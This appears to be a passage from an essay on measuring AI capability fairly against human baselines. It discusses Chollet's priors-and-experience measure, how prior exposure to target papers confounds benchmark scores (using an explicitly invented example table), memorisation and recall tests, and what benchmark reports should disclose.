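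Here Sol is the shortest program that can do the task to a chosen standard, and IS₀ is the intelligent system before any training on the task. H is algorithmic complexity, so H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Sol on a fixed type of computer. H(Sol | IS₀) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use IS₀ as an input. P is therefore the share of the solution that the system already contains, from 0 for nothing useful to 1 for all of it.

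For example, suppose that Sol has a complexity of 1,000 bits, and a program with access to the system needs only 200 bits to produce Sol. The system's priors are then (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.8. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely affects this number. A model that has read eight million papers has high priors only on tasks those papers help to solve.

Chollet measures experience in a similar way, by adding up the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of its training on the task. Roughly speaking, each task then contributes

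skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

In Chollet's measure, generalisation difficulty is how far the solution needed in the test differs from what the system already had and from the solution that was enough in training. A model that contained the original authors' code from the start would have priors close to 1 and a generalisation difficulty close to 0, so it would get almost no credit for reproducing the code. The same rule applies to a person who remembered the code. Whether a tester counts last year's reading as priors or as experience makes little difference, because the formula adds the two.

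#### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique of Chollet's proposal, points out that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin. If one could estimate it to within N bits, subtracting N from its estimates would give a guaranteed minimum for the complexity of any string. A short program could then search for a string with a guaranteed minimum of at least a billion bits and print the first one it found. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, contradicting the guaranteed minimum.

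Another objection in the critique is that the result depends on the programming language. If every program in some other language were a million bits longer, the priors in the example above would be 800 / 1,001,000, or about 0.0008 instead of 0.8.

There are also practical obstacles. Nobody knows the shortest program that solves an open research problem, and a tester would need a complete description of a human baseliner's brain to calculate her priors.

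Chollet acknowledged that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He therefore recommended comparing only systems with sufficiently similar prior knowledge, and stating what knowledge a test assumes. His test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, is meant to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Research benchmarks can't equalise prior knowledge by requiring so little of it, because research depends on acquired knowledge. Briefing the human baseliners, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, at least makes their knowledge more similar to the AI's.

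### Comparing scores with and without exposure

A cruder correction is to record whether each test-taker had already read the target paper for each task, and to report the two sets of scores separately. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Had read the target paper | Had not read it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Model | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Model's lead | 10 | 5 | |

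The model outscores the people by 10 points when both have read the paper and by 5 when neither has. Reading it adds 15 points to the people's score and 20 to the model's.

A benchmark that reports only overall averages could give a very different impression. Suppose that the people had read the target paper in 20% of their attempts, while the model had trained on it for 90% of the tasks. The averages would be

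people: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 45 = 48

model: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68

The model now appears to lead by 20 points, compared with 10 when both sides had read the paper and 5 when neither had. The lead is larger because far more of the model's score comes from tasks it had been exposed to. Correcting only the model's score for exposure would cause the opposite error. If the people had read every target paper, they would keep their 60 while the model dropped to 50, so they would appear to lead by 10.

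Which column to use depends on what the tester wants to know. A forecaster interested in unsolved problems should use the 5-point lead, and an employer whose work mostly involves published methods should use the 10-point lead. Both columns apply the same rule to people and models.

### Other explanations for the difference

Even with real data, a table like this would not prove that reading the paper caused the higher scores, because people who have read a paper may also be stronger experts in its field. If the readers in the example would have scored 53 without having read it, reading added 7 of the 15 points and their greater expertise added the other 8.

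The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Papers with simple, effective methods tend to be widely read and discussed, so the tasks the model had been exposed to could be easier for everyone. If people who had read none of the papers also scored 12 points higher on those tasks than on the rest, most of the model's 20 points would probably reflect difficulty. The 10-point lead is similarly uncertain because the papers people had read may not be the ones in the model's training data.

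With enough human attempts, a tester can correct for some of this by fitting a model of the form

score = a + b + c × R + error

In this formula, a is the person's general ability, b is how easy the task is, R is 1 if the person had read the target paper and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of having read it. A tester can estimate c because some people attempting a task will have read the target paper and others won't have. This doesn't work for a single AI model, because every run shares the same training. The tester would need several models with different knowledge cutoffs, and those models would differ in other ways too.

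A tester could get a cleaner comparison by giving the target paper to a randomly chosen half of the baseliners a week before the attempt, so that readers and non-readers would be equally able on average. With 24 people and a standard deviation of 20 points in their scores, the standard error of the difference would be 20 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 8 points. The 95% interval would then extend about 16 points either way, so an effect of 15 points could easily go undetected. A tester could run the equivalent experiment on a model by training it further on randomly chosen papers, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with duplicates of test questions, but this requires access to the model's weights.

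### Establishing who has read what

Testers can easily ask human participants whether they have come across a study before. Luo and colleagues' experts had to answer this question after each choice, according to the preprint version of their paper. Testers could ask it about every task in a research benchmark.

A recall test can separate some levels of a model's prior exposure to papers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had reported. The model reported recalling 14 of them, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the true value. It may have known what those papers were about, but it showed no sign of knowing their effect sizes.

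*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested how accurately GPT-5.5 could predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The model recognised many of the papers, but its accuracy on them was the same as on the others. When it claimed to recall the conference's decision, it did no better than chance after the researchers corrected for its tendency to answer "accept". Recognising a paper seems not to have helped on this task, so discounting the model's score for it would have been a mistake.

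But recall tests can miss exposure. Luo and colleagues used a common measure that compares how well a model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The measure flagged the Gettysburg Address, which appears on many web pages, as memorised. But for models whose training data is known, scientific articles in that data scored about the same as articles outside it. A model can therefore pass such a test after training on a paper, and may still have learned something from it.

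### What a benchmark should report

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines into a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, is more specific about some details. Testers who follow it report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. These items would reveal a participant's degree and whether she could search the web, but not whether she had already read the target paper.

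Two major AI conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, ask for less. Their checklists include the instructions given to human participants and how much they were paid, according to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026). Of the 22 concerns about evaluation that the review identifies, 14 have no targeted item in either checklist. A standard also has little effect unless developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences.

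A few additions would cover prior reading on both sides:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Related work (level 2) | Similar tasks or competitions they had attempted | Any training aimed at similar tasks |
| Published method (level 3) | Whether they had read the target paper, and roughly when | Publication date of the paper and any preprint, and the model's knowledge cutoff |
| Answer (level 4) | Whether they had seen the code, labels or marking scheme | A search of the training data, or a recall test if that is impossible |
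| Reading for the attempt | Hours of briefing and what it covered | Web access and the pages it opened |
| Scores | Separate results for readers and non-readers, with the number of attempts | Separate results for tasks with and without likely exposure |

The table leaves out general knowledge of the field because there is too much to list. For people, degrees and years of experience are a reasonable substitute.

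If the task hides the published method, the tester should wait until the attempt is over to ask the baseliner what she had read before it began, because naming the target paper earlier would give her something to look up. Her pay should not depend on her answer. Some people will claim to have read papers they have only heard of. Testers can estimate how often this happens by adding a few invented titles to the list, and they can ask the model about the same titles.
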